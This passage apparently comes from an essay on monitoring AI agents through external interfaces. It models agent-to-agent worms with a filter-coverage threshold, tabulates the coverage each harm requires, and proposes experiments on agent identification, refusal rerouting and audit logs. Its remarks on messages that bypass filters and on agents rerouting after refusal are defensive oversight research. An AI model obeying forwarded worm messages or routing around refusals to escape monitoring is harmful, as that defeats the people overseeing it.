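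A worm requires much higher coverage. Suppose each infected agent forwards a message once, and *R* of the agents that receive it would obey. If a filter stops a share *c* of these messages, each infection leads to *R* × (1 − *c*) new ones. The outbreak shrinks if that number is below one, so the filter must achieve

*c* > 1 − 1/*R*.

With ten vulnerable recipients, the filter has to stop more than 90% of the messages. If a limit on forwarding cuts the number to two, stopping just over half is enough. Such a limit can therefore compensate for incomplete coverage. The formula assumes that the filter misses messages at random. If agents outside the filter mostly message each other, the worm can keep spreading among them.

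Deliberate fraud is harder to stop because a fraudster who is refused can try another route, as most of the spam-advertised pharmacies did by finding another bank. How well a refusal works depends on how many practical alternatives remain and how much they cost to use.

A sample of records may be enough to detect slow, widespread harm. To find out whether hiring agents reject older applicants, an auditor needs only a representative set of applications, with the applicants' ages and the outcomes. If only careful employers share their records, the sample will be biased, and collecting more records from those employers won't fix it.

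| Harm | Coverage needed | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent overspends by mistake | All payments from the user's account | Amount and recipient |
| An honest operator's agents malfunction | That operator's requests to the affected service | Operator's identity |
| A worm spreads between agents | More than 1 − 1/*R* of the messages | Message contents or forwarding pattern |
| A fraudster collects money | Nearly all practical ways to get paid | Recipient's identity, and complaints |
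| Many companies' agents discriminate | A representative sample | Personal characteristics and outcomes |
| An agent causes harm entirely on a private machine | Interfaces can't help | None available |

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Websites and gateways can't measure their own coverage, because they have no record of what bypassed them. Researchers could ask volunteers and companies to record at the source everything their agents do, whatever route the agents use, and compare those logs with the records at banks, gateways and websites. They should report coverage both by number of actions and by amount of money, since a thousand searches may matter less than one large payment.

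Few volunteers are likely to be criminals, so researchers would also need to work backwards from known incidents and check whether each harmful action passed through a point where somebody could have recognised and refused it. This would probably overestimate coverage, because people are more likely to discover incidents that left records.

Three experiments would fill other gaps:

- **Identification.** Run the products in the Index on a test website, as Wang and colleagues did with seven browsing agents, and record which ones identify themselves. Then vary whether identified agents get better or worse access, to find out whether operators respond.
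- **Refusal.** Refuse a random share of harmless test tasks at one interface and count how many the agents complete by another route. If most stop, modest coverage may be enough. If most succeed elsewhere, a high coverage figure means little.
- **Records.** Plant known faults and simulated fraud in a test company's agent traffic. Give one group of investigators only the tool names and times, give another the amounts and recipients as well, and give a third the records of several services. Compare how much each group finds, how many false alarms it raises, and how much private information it has to read.

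The experiment with records would also fairly test the system Oswal and Cadeddu describe. If their signed logs helped investigators find many more of the planted faults than ordinary logs did, the extra code and delay might be worthwhile. If most of the improvement came from combining several companies' records, better logging inside one company would not be enough, and the dispute over privacy would be much harder to avoid.
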